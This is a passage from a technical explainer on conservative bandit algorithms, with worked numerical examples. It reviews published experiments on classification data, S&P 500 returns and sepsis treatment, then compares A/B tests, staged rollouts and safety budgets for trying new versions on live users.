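Deb and colleagues avoided the linear assumption by turning six classification datasets into bandit problems. In each of 5,000 rounds, the learner sees an example, such as a picture of clothing, and chooses a class. The loss is 0.01 if the choice is right and 1 if it is wrong. A learner that chooses wrongly doesn't find out the right class, but the experimenters know it, so they can calculate the regret exactly.

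Two conservative algorithms that use neural networks had lower regret than a conservative linear algorithm on all six datasets tested, averaged over ten runs. In 100 runs on four of the datasets, the two algorithms kept to the safety rule, while versions without a safety check broke it in some rounds.

The default in these tests always chooses the same class, so it is much weaker than a company's existing system. With ten equally common classes, it is wrong about 90% of the time, no better than random guessing. Under a rule that allows 10% more errors than the default, a learner could be wrong 99% of the time.

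The theorem's safety check would be far too strict for runs this short. With ten equally common classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, its margin of error would allow at most about 260 experiments in 5,000 rounds, even if the learner's predictions were perfect from the start. Regret would then grow almost linearly. Deb and colleagues report that the regret flattened out, so they apparently used a narrower margin.

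They also tuned the algorithms, trying 21 combinations for the one based on squared loss (seven exploration settings with three step sizes each) and five settings for the linear one. Trial runs on recorded data harm nobody, but a live service would have to try each setting on its own users or choose one without trying it.

Share prices are better suited to this kind of test because the records include every share's daily return. Hu and colleagues ran COMPASS-Hedge on the companies in the S&P 500 index at the start of 2015, using daily prices up to the end of 2024. The default was SPY, a fund that tracks the index. A reward of 0 stands for a daily return of −10% or worse, 0.5 for no change, and 1 for +10% or better. One unit of regret therefore equals 20 percentage points of return, summed over days without compounding.

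They measured regret both to SPY and to NVIDIA, which turned out to be the best share of the decade:

| Strategy | Regret to NVIDIA | Regret to SPY |
|---|---|---|
| SPY alone | 20.0–20.5 | 0 |
| COMPASS-Hedge | 20.0–20.5 | about 0.15 |
| Ordinary Hedge | 21.0–21.5 | above 1 at its 2020–2021 level |

COMPASS-Hedge lost only 0.15 relative to the default, or about 3 percentage points over ten years, while $\log^2 T$, the rate in the theorem, is about 61 for 2,516 trading days. But it did not find the best share, NVIDIA. Its regret of about 20 amounts to some 400 percentage points, the same as holding the index fund, although Hu and colleagues write that it closely tracks NVIDIA.

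The algorithm's rule for leaving the default probably explains this. In this test, the default and ordinary Hedge fell about equally far behind NVIDIA, so Hedge's results didn't justify moving away from the default. An investor in 2015 also couldn't have known which of about 500 shares to hold.

Hu and colleagues included companies that later left the market, which avoids the common mistake of testing only on survivors. But they gave each of these companies a reward of 0 on every day after it left, as if its shares kept losing 10% a day. In reality, when another firm buys a company, the shareholders get paid. Ordinary Hedge starts with about 1/500 of its weight on each share and takes several weeks to move that weight off a losing one, so by a rough calculation it loses 0.03 on each company that leaves. About 35 such companies would be enough to explain a shortfall of 1 against SPY.

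Hu and colleagues tested two other defaults in a further 500 trials, each with 30 randomly chosen shares. When the default was an equal mix of all the shares, COMPASS-Hedge's regret relative to it stayed nearly flat, while ordinary Hedge's varied widely. When the default was the share that had done best in hindsight, COMPASS-Hedge tracked that share, but only because the experimenters had told it in advance which share that was.

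Unlike share prices, which show what other investments would have earned, medical records don't show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment. A test that doesn't treat real people therefore has to generate those responses from a model. *Safely Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' paper on protecting each episode, reports a test on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The algorithm learned while performing well compared with the baseline policy for every patient. If the model in such a test omits a rare side effect, the algorithm will look safe even if it would often cause that side effect in practice.

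### Learning from the default's own records

A company whose default already varies its actions can learn from past data before it changes anything. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke developed such a method, the Safe Exploration Algorithm or SEA, in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*. It works as follows:

1. Run the default and record each context, the action taken, its probability and the reward.
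2. Train a new policy on these records.
3. Use the records to calculate a lower confidence bound on what the new policy would earn.
4. Switch to the new policy once this bound is above the default's reward, and keep learning from the new records.

The estimate in step 3 uses importance weighting, so a recorded reward counts twice if the new policy would take the recorded action twice as often as the default did.

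Suppose the default randomly shows page A to 90% of visitors and page B to 10%. A gets clicks from 5% of its visitors and B from 6%, so the default averages 0.051 clicks per visitor. A new policy would always show B. An estimate of its click rate from the default's records counts each click on B ten times and each click on A as zero. This gives the right average of 0.06 but adds a lot of noise, so it takes about 29,000 visitors for the estimate to be two standard errors above the default's 0.051.

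If the default shows B to only 1% of visitors, this takes about 245,000 visitors. SEA cannot make the estimate if the default never shows B.

SEA loses nothing relative to the default while it waits, because it gets its trials from the default's random choices, as Müller and colleagues' algorithm does. If SEA checks the bound many times, it needs a margin wider than two standard errors, or a poor policy will eventually pass by luck.

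In experiments on text classification and document retrieval, SEA performed at least as well as the default throughout and later found better policies. Like those of Deb and colleagues, these experiments start from datasets with known right answers, so the reward is known for any action the new policy takes. A company that switches to a new policy can learn these rewards only from its users.

### Trying a new version on live users

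The experiments above all used simulations or recorded data. Suppose a company instead runs an A/B test that shows a new version to a share $p$ of its live users. If the default earns $\mu_0$ per user and the new version earns nothing, the average reward is

$$(1-p)\,\mu_0 + p \times 0 = (1-p)\,\mu_0.$$

With $p = 0.1$, the company loses 10% of its revenue, and it cannot lose more on average as long as the new version's reward is never negative. A test on 10% of users therefore satisfies the 10% rule in expectation at every moment, without confidence bounds or a safety budget.

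The cap does not protect the users in the test. If the website has a million users, 100,000 get a version that may not work at all. If it shows each person the same version on every visit, the same 100,000 bear any loss for the whole test.

Even the cap on revenue can fail. If a single customer brings in a fifth of the revenue and ends up in the test group, the company can lose 20%. A faulty version may also slow down servers that all users share. If customers leave for good, the company also loses their spending after the test ends.

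A fixed split is also slow to benefit from an improvement. If the new page gets 0.01 more clicks per visitor, a test on a million visitors loses 9,000 clicks by showing 90% of them the old page. In the earlier two-action example, Conservative UCB also began by trying the other action once in ten rounds, but it had permanently stopped using the default by about round 425.

A staged rollout increases the share of visitors who get the new version in steps, for example from 1% to 5%, 25% and finally 100%. Software monitors clicks, crashes or other measures and stops the rollout if they get much worse. This works very well for serious faults. If 5% of visitors normally click, the chance that 200 in a row don't click is about 1 in 28,000. So if a new page gets no clicks, the software can stop it after about 200 visitors, losing only about ten clicks.

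Small declines are much harder to detect. If the new page lowers the click rate from 5% to 4.9%, the software needs about 430,000 visitors to that page before the drop reaches three standard errors. A site with a million visitors a day reaches that number in 43 days at the 1% stage but in less than two days at the 25% stage. A rollout that spends one day on each stage will probably release the worse page to everyone, and the site will then lose 1,000 clicks a day.

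Frequent checks can also stop a harmless release by mistake. If 24 independent hourly checks each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 71% of harmless releases would trigger at least one alarm in a day. Checks on accumulating data reuse earlier data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Confidence bounds that hold in all rounds at once, like those in Conservative UCB, avoid this problem.

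The two methods differ in what they require before users see a new version. A staged rollout continues until there is evidence of harm. A conservative bandit starts an experiment only when its safety budget covers the worst result that is still plausible. A company could combine them by using the safety budget to set the size of each stage. If the budget is $Z$ and the next stage covers $m$ visitors, the largest share that is safe even for a worthless page is

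$$p = \alpha + \frac{Z}{\mu_0 m}.$$

After a million visitors to a default that earns 0.05 per visitor, the 10% rule gives a budget of 5,000. The company could then show the new page to 20% of the next million visitors. If it had started showing the new page immediately, it could have shown it to only 10% of the first million.

Automatic stopping also affects the learning algorithm. Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager who lets an algorithm handle part of the traffic and shuts it down if losses pass a threshold. An ordinary learner might eventually find the best page, but its early experiments could get it shut down first. On this view, a conservative algorithm learns less at first so that it can keep running.

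A live trial would test assumptions built into the simulations. Conservative UCB assumes that the default's average reward stays the same, but people may click less at weekends. If the default's average drops from 0.05 to 0.04 on a Saturday, a learner that also earns 0.04 but still uses 0.05 as its baseline will calculate a 20% shortfall, even though it is matching the default. A/B tests avoid this error by showing both versions over the same period. Once Conservative UCB stops playing the default, it has no current data on what the default would earn.

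The company could keep showing the default to 1% of visitors, which gives up 1% of the improvement. Out of a million visitors, 10,000 would see the default, and its measured click rate would have a standard error of about 4% of its value. This estimate is good enough for a rough check of a 10% rule but useless for checking a 1% rule.

The company still couldn't measure its regret. It never sees what each visitor would have done on the other pages, and it knows little about pages that the algorithm dropped after a few trials. To find out whether one of those was the best, it would have to show them to many more visitors, risking the loss that the algorithm was meant to avoid.
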